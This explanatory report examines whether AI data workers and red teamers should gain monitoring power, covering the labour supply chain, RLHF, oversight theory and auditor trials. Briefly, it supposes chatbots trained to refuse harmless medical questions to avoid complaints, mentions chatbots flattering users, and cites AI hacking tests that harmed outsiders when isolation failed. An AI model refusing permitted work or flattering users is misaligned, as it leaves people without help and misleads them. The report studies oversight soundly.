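# Should the people who label and red team AI systems hold monitoring power?

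## Who labels and red teams AI systems, and who checks the work now

AI companies rely on people to prepare training data and judge what their systems produce. Other workers, called red teamers, attack the systems to find faults before customers do. Many of these people have no contract with the AI company and instead work for an outsourcing firm or freelance through an online platform. They handle training data and unfinished models that the public never sees, and they know from experience what the work pays and how it affects them. But the AI companies largely decide which checks take place and who reads the findings.

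Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, called on technology and outsourcing companies to open channels such as data worker oversight boards, and added that a board without real authority would change little. We don't yet know whether channels run by these workers would catch safety and welfare problems that the companies' own checks miss. Welfare problems here means harm to the workers, to people who use AI systems, or to people who appear in the systems' data.

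### What the workers do

A data worker is anyone paid to label, rate, write or moderate material that a company uses to train or check an AI system. Technology firms use the resulting datasets, and so do banks, insurers, health services and defence agencies, according to Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* (2026).

Annotators mark up raw material so that a program can learn to recognise what is in it. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, described one task to the news agency AFP, whose report Dawn published as *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Labellers zoom in on dead people's wounds in crime-scene photographs and trace the outlines to help a system learn to write autopsy reports.

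Raters judge a system's output. Josh Dzieza of The Verge followed an out-of-work content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, in a feature that also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). On one project, Katya read conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English, and judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. On an earlier project, she spent hours on each task, writing the question herself, along with an ideal answer and a long checklist of what makes an answer ideal.

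Content moderators decide whether a text, image or video breaks a platform's rules, and their decisions can serve as training labels for automated filters. Du and Okolo cite a former moderator who read up to 700 sexually explicit and violent texts a day.

A red teamer tries to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can find the fault. Some red teamers work under contract. Workers who have sued the vendor Scale AI in the United States said they had to hold conversations with a chatbot on topics such as how to poison a person. Other red teamers are salaried employees of the AI company. OpenAI has described how its own experts do what it informally calls "vibe checks", talking to each new model before launch to get a feel for whether it responds helpfully and respectfully.

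### How many there are, and who

Nobody has a reliable count of data labourers. Du and Okolo cite a World Bank range of 150 to 430 million, but that range matches the Bank's estimate for all online gig workers, including web designers and translators. For the United States, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimated that the industry provided some earnings to nearly 200,000 people in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. Scale AI commissioned that research, as Oxford Economics discloses, and supplied some of the data behind the estimate.

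Vendors' own totals are harder to interpret. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), put the firm's network at more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that on any given day Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million in total, which comes to roughly $133 each. If both figures are right, most of the network works rarely or not at all.

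The upper end of the market has grown quickly. In 2023 the best-known data workers were the outsourced Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour making ChatGPT less toxic. Perrigo brought them to public notice in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reported that vendors now also recruit lawyers, investment bankers, programmers and journalists, some at $150 an hour or more. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 US annotators and found that 84% held at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. All of them worked on Scale AI's Outlier platform, so the survey does not represent the whole industry.

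*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that most data workers still get work through microtask platforms, as independent providers with low and insecure pay. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, told AFP of earning between five and 25 US cents a task across five platforms. AFP also found that one Scale AI subsidiary, Outlier, offered experts $30 to $50 an hour, while another, Remotasks, paid around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI replied that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates.

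Degrees alone do not separate the tiers. The German development agency GIZ found in *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) that many low-paid workers in Africa and Asia are graduates too. Expert vendors, however, sell their workers' qualifications to customers and pay the workers something for them. This matters for oversight because a banker who grades financial analysis can recognise a dangerous error that a general labeller would miss, but is no more likely to know which company's model made it.

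### From AI company to vendor to worker

The AI company usually starts by deciding what data it wants and writing or approving the instructions for producing it. A vendor, meaning a firm or platform that supplies data workers, then recruits people, splits the job into tasks and hands them out. Workers complete the tasks, reviewers check them, and the vendor delivers the finished data.

Katya's experience shows how little of this chain a worker sees. A recruitment post from one firm led her to the website of another, Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her. Mercor required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined a Slack channel with several hundred people who were already writing prompts and checklists, and her work then went to reviewers. Managers referred only to "the client" and didn't tell her whose model she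 was training or why. The project stopped two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced that the client's work was over.

The vendors differ in ways that affect what a worker could report and to whom:

- Open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Appen post small tasks to scattered people whom they class as independent contractors and pay by the task.
- Outsourcing firms such as Sama and Teleperformance put workers in offices, usually on short contracts, under team leaders and quality auditors. GIZ noted that sharing a building makes it easier for colleagues to support one another and organise, though it also makes surveillance easier.
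- Expert brokers such as Mercor and Surge place professionals on projects for AI laboratories.
- Some technology companies run their own task systems. Microsoft's staff post work on one of these, and vendors recruit the outside workers who do it.

Subcontracting can add further layers between workers and AI companies. Participants in GIZ's African consultation said workers often could not tell who was responsible for their wages, grievances or mental health. Du and Okolo point to Kenyan labellers on Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. The AI companies also keep a formal distance from the workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that, for its Claude 3 models, data work platforms were "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". A worker who finds a fault in a model therefore answers to a different firm from the one responsible for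 the fault.

### How ratings enter training

A chatbot begins as a program that continues text, trained on an enormous body of writing. Human judgment then shapes it through a technique that engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline, it works like this:

1. Workers write example questions and good answers, and the company trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one.
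3. The company uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
4. The company adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds, so that its answers earn higher scores.

In the third step, the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B). The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

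Ratings affect far more answers than any rater reads. If the instructions lead raters to favour a confident tone, the reward model will score confident answers highly even on questions that no human has checked. Human choices are also only one source of preference signals. Jessica (2025) observed in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* that OpenAI takes some of its preference signals from ChatGPT itself.

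The newer expert work is meant to address a weakness in this method. According to the feature carried by 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to see whether it works. No such test exists for a legal memo or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write checklists that a program can use to mark thousands of answers. These professionals decide in detail what counts as good work for the model, but they seldom learn what happens to their checklists.

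### Where red teaming falls

Military planners coined the term "red teaming" for having some of their own forces play the enemy, and computer security firms adopted it. In AI, the main effort usually comes after training has produced a candidate for release. Testers try to draw out hateful, dangerous or false responses, and the company can then retrain the model, add a filter or release it as it is. Smaller exercises take place throughout development, and testing continues after launch.

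*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four Microsoft researchers, describes red teaming by salaried teams, vendors' crowd workers, outside experts and volunteers. In its early work, Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowd workers to "make the AI behave badly" and score the replies for harm. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly specialists in cybersecurity or in policing online platforms. At the DEF CON hacking conference that August, over 2,000 volunteers attacked several companies' models.

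In most of these arrangements, the company picks the harms to look for. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms first asked their own engineers to judge harmful content and underestimated what women and minorities faced. They also say it is unclear how many of the problems red teamers find get fixed. Their essay is based on observation and earlier research, and outsiders have had little chance to study commercial red teams directly.

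### The checks that companies run now

Before releasing a model, a developer typically runs it through automated evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. OpenAI's evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. It also runs A/B tests, in which it gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. Red teaming and expert testing add human judgment, but the developer can set that judgment aside. In 2025, OpenAI did so with some testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update, a decision that Willison (2025) criticised.

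Developers report much of this in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent example. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on repeated evaluations, external testing and the release decision, and less than a page on crowd workers.

An AI company can set standards for working conditions in its contract with a vendor, and either company can hire an auditor to inspect pay records and offices. Anthropic says it uses only platforms that pay fairly. AI companies publish little that outsiders could use to test such claims, which is partly why academic ratings such as Fairwork's exist.

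Control over these checks usually falls out as follows.

| Check | Who chooses the scope | Who pays | Who sees the full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | AI company | AI company | AI company, which publishes a selection |
| Trials on small groups of users | AI company | AI company | AI company |
| In-house red teaming | AI company | AI company | AI company |
| Commissioned red teaming | AI company, sometimes with experts' advice | AI company, in money or in kind | AI company; each tester knows only part |
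| Testing by government institutes | Institute, within the access it obtains | Taxpayers | Institute and AI company |
| Audits of vendors' labour conditions | AI company or vendor | AI company or vendor | Whoever commissioned the audit |

Apart from the government tests, these are company-led audits, in which the company under scrutiny, or its customer, decides or pays for the scope, the auditor and the publication of results. They can be technically strong because nobody else has the same access to the model. But an outsider who reads a clean result cannot easily tell whether there was no problem or nobody looked for one.

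Vendors have also started to sell evaluations. Mercor now builds them for businesses, and Foody wrote that AI laboratories and business customers draw on the same network of experts. So data workers already do much of the checking, but customers specify the work and keep the results.

### What a reporting channel might catch

A reporting channel is any route set up for workers to raise problems, such as a hotline, a committee or a regulator's inbox. The problems it could reveal depend on what workers are in a position to notice.

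The most obvious problems for these workers to notice are faults in the model. A rater may see a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine or flatter users across many conversations. But each worker sees only a small sample of the model's responses, and the company may already have corrected the fault in a later version.

Misuse of people's data is harder to recognise. Someone grading real conversations, as Katya did, may come across a name, an address or an account of an illness. The worker can see that the material is private but cannot know whether the user agreed to let strangers read it. GIZ's African participants said that workers are often not told what a dataset is for.

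Workers who label and red team AI systems hold most of the evidence of how the work harms them. In a 2025 survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, cited by Du and Okolo, the labour rights group Equidem recorded 60 separate incidents of psychological harm. Some harm is particular to red teaming. Gillespie and colleagues describe "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethics, in people who spend their days imagining how a trafficker or a harasser would think. An audit that inspects only offices and payslips could miss such harm.

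### Four monitoring powers

Monitoring power can mean very different things, and a scheme may grant one kind while withholding the rest. There are four:

- The power to report lets a worker take a problem to someone independent. A rater who sees the dangerous dose could tell an ombuds office that answers to neither the vendor nor the AI company.
- Access to information would let that rater learn which company owns the model, read the full instructions and find out whether anyone acted on earlier warnings.
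- The power to investigate would allow the ombuds office, or a workers' committee, to obtain logs, question managers and test whether the released model still makes the mistake.
- The power to impose consequences would allow somebody to delay a release, order back pay or end a vendor's contract.

Research on supervising AI systems in use makes a similar distinction. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They argue that intervening requires both understanding when to act and having enough control to do so. They warn that a badly designed scheme can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Their main example is a radiologist checking an AI tool's reading of a scan, but a rater who could only report problems to a hotline would be in much the same position.

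Most data workers today have only parts of these powers. They can usually complain to a supervisor, and Scale AI told AFP that it offers an anonymous support hotline. Neither is a power to report unless someone independent receives the complaint. GIZ found that concerns tend to get lost between layers of management, and non-disclosure agreements, which forbid workers to discuss the job, discourage them from complaining elsewhere.

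Labelers and red teamers see individual texts or images, often in more detail than any executive does, but not the purpose of the dataset or the rest of the results. Many cannot find out how the vendor calculates their performance scores. Mostly, they are the ones being investigated, through cameras and software that record their pauses and errors. Scale AI says workers may stop a disturbing task whenever they choose, which can spare the worker but does not oblige the company to change the model.

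In-house red teamers are better placed in some ways because they tend to have secure jobs and understand how the models work, and some can examine a system's inner workings. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that these red teamers may still be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Volunteers at an event like DEF CON are more independent, but they have to negotiate access with the companies and depend on the companies' goodwill to fix any problems they find.

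## The arguments for and against giving these workers monitoring power

Most of the theory that bears on oversight by workers is older than the AI industry. Political scientists developed it to explain how legislatures supervise government agencies, and economists and lawyers used it to explain why inspectors are lenient with factories. It gives good reasons to think that data workers and red teamers would catch problems that company-led audits miss, but also reasons to expect biased complaints, leaks and many false alarms.

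### Workers as fire alarms

A rater may read a model's answers all week, while an auditor visits an office for a few days or runs a fixed set of tests. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the people who label a dataset are unusually well placed to notice its defects, such as groups of people who barely appear in it. The paper reports interviews with 52 people who commission data work on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many of these customers had untested ideas about who the workers were and what they could do, and screened them with improvised trial tasks. The interviews show how customers waste workers' knowledge, but they don't measure how many defects workers would find if asked.

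Whistleblowing cases also suggest that insiders are important for exposing wrongdoing. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled people from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 90% had worked for the organisation they exposed. But the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded. About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and nearly all the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing, whereas a rater who cannot name the client knows much less.

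Complaints can also stretch a small inspection budget. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, gave the classic account in a study of how the US Congress controls government agencies. In a "police patrol" system, the overseer looks for trouble at its own expense. In a "fire alarm" system, the overseer gives other people ways to complain and looks into their complaints. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain that fire alarms are attractive because other people do the work of noticing problems, and because an agency that expects complaints may behave better.

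In the theory's terms, automated evaluations and scheduled audits of vendors are police patrols, while a reporting channel for data workers would be a fire alarm. The theory therefore supports giving these workers the power to report, provided that somebody with the power to investigate responds to their reports.

Cameron and Gordon also review why alarms can mislead. Students complain about grades that are too low and almost never about grades that are too high, so a professor who relies on complaints will correct a teaching assistant only for grading too harshly. Raters might likewise object to a guideline that costs them pay and keep quiet about one that lets them approve bad answers quickly. The published version of the chapter, in *Accountability Reconsidered* (2023), adds that politicians who know someone is watching may act to avoid bad news even when this hurts voters. An AI company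 could similarly keep its most contentious material away from outside raters.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor usually wants the client to hire it again, and a client that dislikes a harsh report can choose a different auditor next time. Suppose future work from the client is worth F to the auditor, and a harsh report has probability r of losing it. Suppose also that an outsider exposes an overlooked fault with probability q, and that exposure costs the auditor L in penalties and lost reputation. An auditor that cares only about money will be lenient whenever rF exceeds qL.

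For example, if F is $500,000 and r is 40%, honesty costs the auditor $200,000 on average. If L is $2 million but q is only 5%, leniency costs $100,000 on average, so the auditor loses less by being lenient.

A regulator could change this by choosing the auditor and paying it from a common fund, which lowers r. Economists tested such reforms in a randomised trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Workers could also change it by reporting what the auditor overlooked. If their reports raise q to 15%, the expected cost of leniency rises to $300,000 and honesty becomes the better choice. So the power to report could improve company-led audits even if workers never conduct one.

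Real auditors also care about their professional standing, and in-house testers earn a salary instead of a fee. But a manager who wants to launch a model on time can put similar pressure on a salaried tester. *New buzzword, same problem* (LeBaron, Anner and Kyritsis, 2019) lists auditors' conflicts of interest among several reasons why labour audits fail in global supply chains. Others include cheating by suppliers and weak follow-up when auditors find violations. Paying auditors differently would not by itself make anyone act on their findings.

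### Guarding against capture

Public inspectors don't depend on fees from the firms they inspect, but those firms can still win them over. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a trade-off in having the same inspector deal with the same firm for years. The two learn to trust each other, and the firm may fix problems without a legal fight. But the same familiarity makes it easier for the inspector to overlook serious violations or take bribes. Rotating inspectors makes capture harder but loses that trust.

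Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an arrangement they called tripartism, which would give an outside group much more than the power to report. The group would receive all the information that the regulator has and have a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the firm. It could also sue or prosecute the firm on the same terms as the regulator.

They think trade unions qualify, even though unions look after their own members. Their simplest example is a workplace safety inspection in which an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, gets a copy of the findings and can pursue enforcement if the inspector unreasonably declines to. When they wrote this, most Australian states had recently moved in this direction.

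They also offered a mathematical argument. A firm must win over the regulator and all N groups, because any one uncaptured group can still go to court. If each costs C to win over, the total is (N + 1)C, while the firm's gain from breaking the rules does not grow with N. If breaking the rules is worth $1 million and C is $400,000, capturing the regulator alone is profitable, but capturing two groups as well brings the cost to $1.2 million, more than the firm would gain. Members can also replace leaders who sell out, or leave and start a rival group.

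Ayres and Braithwaite called their case purely theoretical, and they wrote that tripartism will fail where the weaker party has no base of power or information. Legal rights alone are not enough, so the state may also have to pay for technical and legal help. For example, a freelance rater on a two-week project would have little use for a right to sue a company whose name the vendor conceals.

Tripartism was also designed to enforce existing rules, and AI may lack such rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. A third party with standing to prosecute could not bring a case over such a release.

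### Objections to giving workers more power

Data workers see only fragments of the AI systems they work on, and some are not prepared to judge even those. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 US data workers, which the union's Alphabet branch ran with the advocacy group TechEquity. It found that 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to a target time said the target was often too short for accurate work. The union has an interest in such findings, but they also count against its own members as witnesses, because rushed and poorly trained raters will raise false alarms and miss real faults.

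Workers also have their own interests, which could bias their reports. In the same survey, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A worker with these concerns might exaggerate a fault to slow a project down, or say nothing because a halted project means no pay. An overseer would need to know which bias applied.

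Paying for reports could add another distortion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that rewards might tempt employees to invent allegations. Beri and Baker nevertheless favour rewards, perhaps 10–30% of any sanction a regulator collects. Because the money would come only out of a sanction, an employee who invented an allegation would be paid only if it survived an investigation.

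Leaders of a workers' group might have reasons to fight when they could settle. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that a union leader can sometimes win more votes through a glorious defeat than through quiet negotiation. They discuss a study of 34 US states by the political scientist John Scholz, who found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. But Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest that groups become inflexible when regulators usually shut them out, because they cannot count on a second chance. If so, a permanent seat might make a workers' group easier to deal with.

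Outside scrutiny can also make people too cautious. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, contrasts internal overseers who are biased against the public with external ones who make officials worry too much about being investigated. A developer with similar worries might train a chatbot to refuse harmless medical questions because refusals are less likely to cause complaints.

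Wider access also raises the risk of leaks. Red teamers know which requests get past a model's safeguards, and a list of those requests would be useful to an attacker. But the risk depends on what workers can see, and a rater who has the full instructions can report faults well without having a copy of the model.

Specialists should probably keep running some tests even if these workers gain monitoring power. Checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes expert knowledge and secure facilities. Cybersecurity tests can harm outsiders when the isolation fails. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes incidents in which this happened.

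Finally, companies can capture the workers' group itself. LeBaron and colleagues describe factory "participation committees" that don't represent the workforce and that managers often control. A vendor could gain similar control cheaply by giving the best-paid tasks to friendly representatives. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues more generally that Ayres and Braithwaite underrated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Open elections and rival groups offer some protection, but both are hard to organise among freelancers who never meet.

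### Ten raters and one fault

Suppose ten raters each encounter the same fault in a chatbot, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. Each has a 30% chance of recognising the fault, and a rater who recognises it has only a 10% chance of reporting it, perhaps because the vendor has taken tasks away from people who complained.

The chance that any one rater both recognises and reports the fault is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. The chance that none of the ten reports it is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one report is about 26%.

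Now suppose that the raters trust the channel more, and half of those who recognise the fault report it. Each rater's chance of reporting rises to 15%, and the chance of at least one report rises to 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, even though the raters are no better at spotting faults. If the company had instead trained every rater to recognise the fault, but still only 10% dared to report it, the chance would be about 65%. On these numbers, a company that trains its raters but ignores retaliation would still miss about a third of such faults.

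The calculation assumes that the raters are independent, meaning that one rater missing a mistake doesn't make another more likely to miss it. Shared guidelines break this assumption. For example, instructions that favour a confident tone may lead all ten raters to approve the same mistake.

In an extreme case, the guidelines would lead all ten raters to recognise the same 30% of faults and miss the other 70%. The average rater would still recognise as many faults as before, but if half of those who recognise a fault report it, the chance of at least one report falls from 80% to just under 30%. Hiring a thousand more raters to follow the same guidelines would not help. A few people who work from different instructions, or red teamers who work from none, would add much more.

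Fear can spread through a team in the same way. If a vendor dismisses one worker on a team of ten for complaining, the other nine may all keep quiet.

### Sorting true reports from false alarms

Making reports easier to file also brings in more mistaken ones. Suppose workers check 100,000 items, of which 1 in 1,000 contains a serious fault. If they reported 80% of the faulty items and 2% of the sound ones, they would file 80 true reports and 1,998 false ones. Only about 4% of the reports would be true, even though the workers judged nearly 98% of the items correctly, because sound items far outnumber faulty ones.

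The workers' reports would still help inspectors, even though most would be false alarms. An inspector who picked items at random would find one fault in every 1,000, while an inspector who read only the reports would find one in every 26, or about 38 times as many faults per hour. But at ten minutes each, reading all 2,078 reports would take one person almost nine working weeks.

A second worker could check each reported item to sort the true reports from the false ones. If the second worker has the same accuracy and judges independently, 64 true reports and about 40 false ones will survive, so around 62% of the remaining reports will be true. However, the scheme will then miss 36 of the 100 faults instead of 20. The check will also work less well than calculated here if both workers follow the same mistaken guideline, because the second will confirm the first one's errors.

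It makes sense to treat reports differently according to the possible harm. A specialist should promptly review even a single report that a model gives usable instructions for poisoning someone, while a complaint about a chatbot's tone can wait until other workers make the same complaint. Error rates depend on the task and the rater, so any threshold for how many reports prompt a review would need to be checked against measured rater error.

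Evidence that an outsider can check would help more than another opinion. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections, a challenger's alarm can inform voters well, but only if they can verify it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake. Faults in a model are easier to check than some other problems because a worker can often submit the exact request that produced the bad answer, and an investigator can try it again. However, the investigator needs access to the same version of the model and should try the request several times because a chatbot's answers vary. Checking claims about unpaid wages requires pay records, and checking claims about psychological harm may require interviews.

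If nobody sorts the reports well, the channel may stop working. Cameron and Gordon discuss research on US appeals courts in which a judge who dissents too often can lead the Supreme Court to ignore the dissents. A company could likewise stop reading reports after too many false alarms. It could also use the false alarms as an excuse to stop reading, which is a reason to have someone independent sort the reports.

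### Why a silent channel is hard to interpret

When a reporting channel receives no complaints, there may be nothing wrong, or people may be too afraid to report. LeBaron and colleagues cite Elevate, a company that sells labour audits and worker surveys. In a webinar, Elevate acknowledged that thousands of factory audits in China had produced one report of harassment, and that this did not mean harassment was absent.

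An overseer may learn little from the ten raters' silence. Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the dangerous fault, and then hears nothing from any of them. Leaving false alarms aside, the overseer should lower the estimate to about 16% if the raters report half of the faults they recognise, but only to about 42% if they report a tenth. The overseer usually doesn't know which reporting rate applies. For the same reason, a rise in complaints after a company improves its channel may be good news, because raters may be reporting more of the faults they recognise.

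Acting too readily on complaints can even make people less willing to complain. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel model an overseer, a potential wrongdoer and a witness. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness if the overseer intervenes. If the overseer intervenes only after a report, the wrongdoer knows from any intervention that the witness has talked. The threat then becomes easy to carry out, and the witness stays silent.

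The overseer can protect workers who report problems by also inspecting some vendors at random. Suppose that workers at 10 out of 100 vendors have complained. If an inspector visits only those 10, each of them knows that somebody complained. If the inspector also visits 30 of the others at random, a visited vendor can infer only a one-in-four chance that somebody there complained. The inspector spends more time on vendors where nobody has complained, but may hear from more workers the following year. A randomised trial on harassment reporting has tested a related way of protecting people who report.

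This kind of cover is harder to provide in data work. A vendor's logs usually show which worker handled which item, so a report that quotes a conversation may identify the worker who reported it. Investigators could wait until several workers have seen similar material, or reproduce the fault themselves and cite only their own test.

### Four positions on who should hold the power

People who accept much of this theory still disagree about who should do the monitoring. The four main positions would divide the powers as follows.

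| Position | Who receives reports | Who gets access to information | Who investigates | Who imposes consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-run monitoring | A body independent of the companies | Workers' organisations and that body | The independent body | The independent body, under binding contracts |
| Company channels with worker input | The AI company or vendor | Workers, as far as the company allows | The company | The company |
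| Professional or state auditors | A public office | Auditors and officials | Auditors and officials | Regulators and courts |
| No added power | Supervisors, as now | Selected company staff | The company | The company |

LeBaron and colleagues argue for worker-run monitoring, drawing on farms and clothing factories. They think better detection alone cannot solve the problem, because buyers' demands for low prices and quick delivery give suppliers a financial reason to suppress organising. A survey app that sends workers' answers to the company leaves these pressures in place. LeBaron and colleagues want workers to lead the setting and monitoring of standards, and the companies at the top of the supply chain to accept legally binding duties. Kyritsis worked for a network that promotes this model, so their account of its success is an advocate's. For data workers, the argument implies that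 the AI company should sign the agreement along with the vendor. Such an agreement would depend on the freedom to organise and bargain without fear of breaching an NDA, which Communications Workers of America asks for.

The first argument for company channels is that the company can rewrite a confusing guideline or retrain a model without waiting for an outside body to prove a violation. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, comes close to this position in *AI and Human Rights*. It found that decisions affecting data workers are spread across many teams within a company and many firms in the supply chain. It wants companies to extend their existing human rights checks to data work and to involve workers' organisations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, describes teams at some companies that revised pay, provided mental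 health resources and improved communication between engineers and annotators. These changes are useful, but companies that make them voluntarily can also withdraw them.

Beri and Baker argue that the state should run a central whistleblower office for the AI industry, which would receive reports, investigate them and protect the people who send them. Such an office could compare complaints across companies and employ specialists to examine sensitive material in confidence. Their main precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Protection is central to the plan because employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases Beri and Baker studied. They examined how to attract reports but largely left the problem of processing them to others, although they call for enough staff to sift them.

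Professional evaluators from outside the company might do some of this work, but they need protection too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a proposed US law could leave these evaluators unprotected when they work for a separate testing organisation. They might see that a company has published only its favourable results but have no protected way to say so.

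Few people openly argue that workers should gain no power. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes surprising agreement on stronger whistleblower protection, even among people who fought over other AI laws. Companies nevertheless put the fourth position into practice when they hide a client's name from raters and forbid them to discuss the work. The security argument for this secrecy is that vendors recruit huge numbers of people online and cannot vet them all thoroughly, and a single leak about how to defeat a safeguard could do lasting damage. The California expert group took such risks seriously, as did OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* in its discussion of trade secrets, but both still supported protected reporting. They were right to, because security is a good reason not to give every rater access to test results, but a much weaker reason to stop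 a rater from describing a fault in confidence to an official whom the government has already cleared to see such material.

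## Randomised trials of auditors, safety committees and reporting channels

Disagreements about who should monitor AI companies are partly about facts, such as whether auditors report more honestly when clients can't choose them, and whether safety committees make workplaces safer. Researchers have tested such questions in randomised trials, which use chance to decide which firms or workers get a new arrangement. A later difference between the groups is then probably due to the arrangement rather than to the kind of firm that would have volunteered for it.

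Four studies are relevant to monitoring power, but none involved AI workers. The hotline study had no comparison group, so it is a field test rather than a full trial.

| Study | Sample | What chance decided | Power it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat, 2009–10 | 473 industrial plants | Whether the plant chose and paid its own auditor | To investigate |
| Safety committees in Bangladesh, 2017–18 | 84 garment factories | Whether foreign buyers enforced the law on committees | To investigate, with consequences from buyers |
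| Harassment surveys in Bangladesh | 2,245 garment workers | How the survey handled their answers | To report |
| Company hotlines in the United States, 2017 | 250 large firms | Which firms received test reports, and in what order | To report |

### Auditors whom the client cannot choose

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

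Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. Chance put 233 plants into the new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

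- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks, and only 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

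Near the end, the engineers also re-checked plants in the old system. The ordinary auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of about 16 to 31 points. Better auditors don't seem to explain the change, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that couldn't choose them. When the researchers also allowed for each plant's true pollution, this comparison pointed the same way but was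 too imprecise to be conclusive.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings normally vary. The confidence interval is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.41. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because mainly the dirtiest plants had reason to fear the consequences of an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit.

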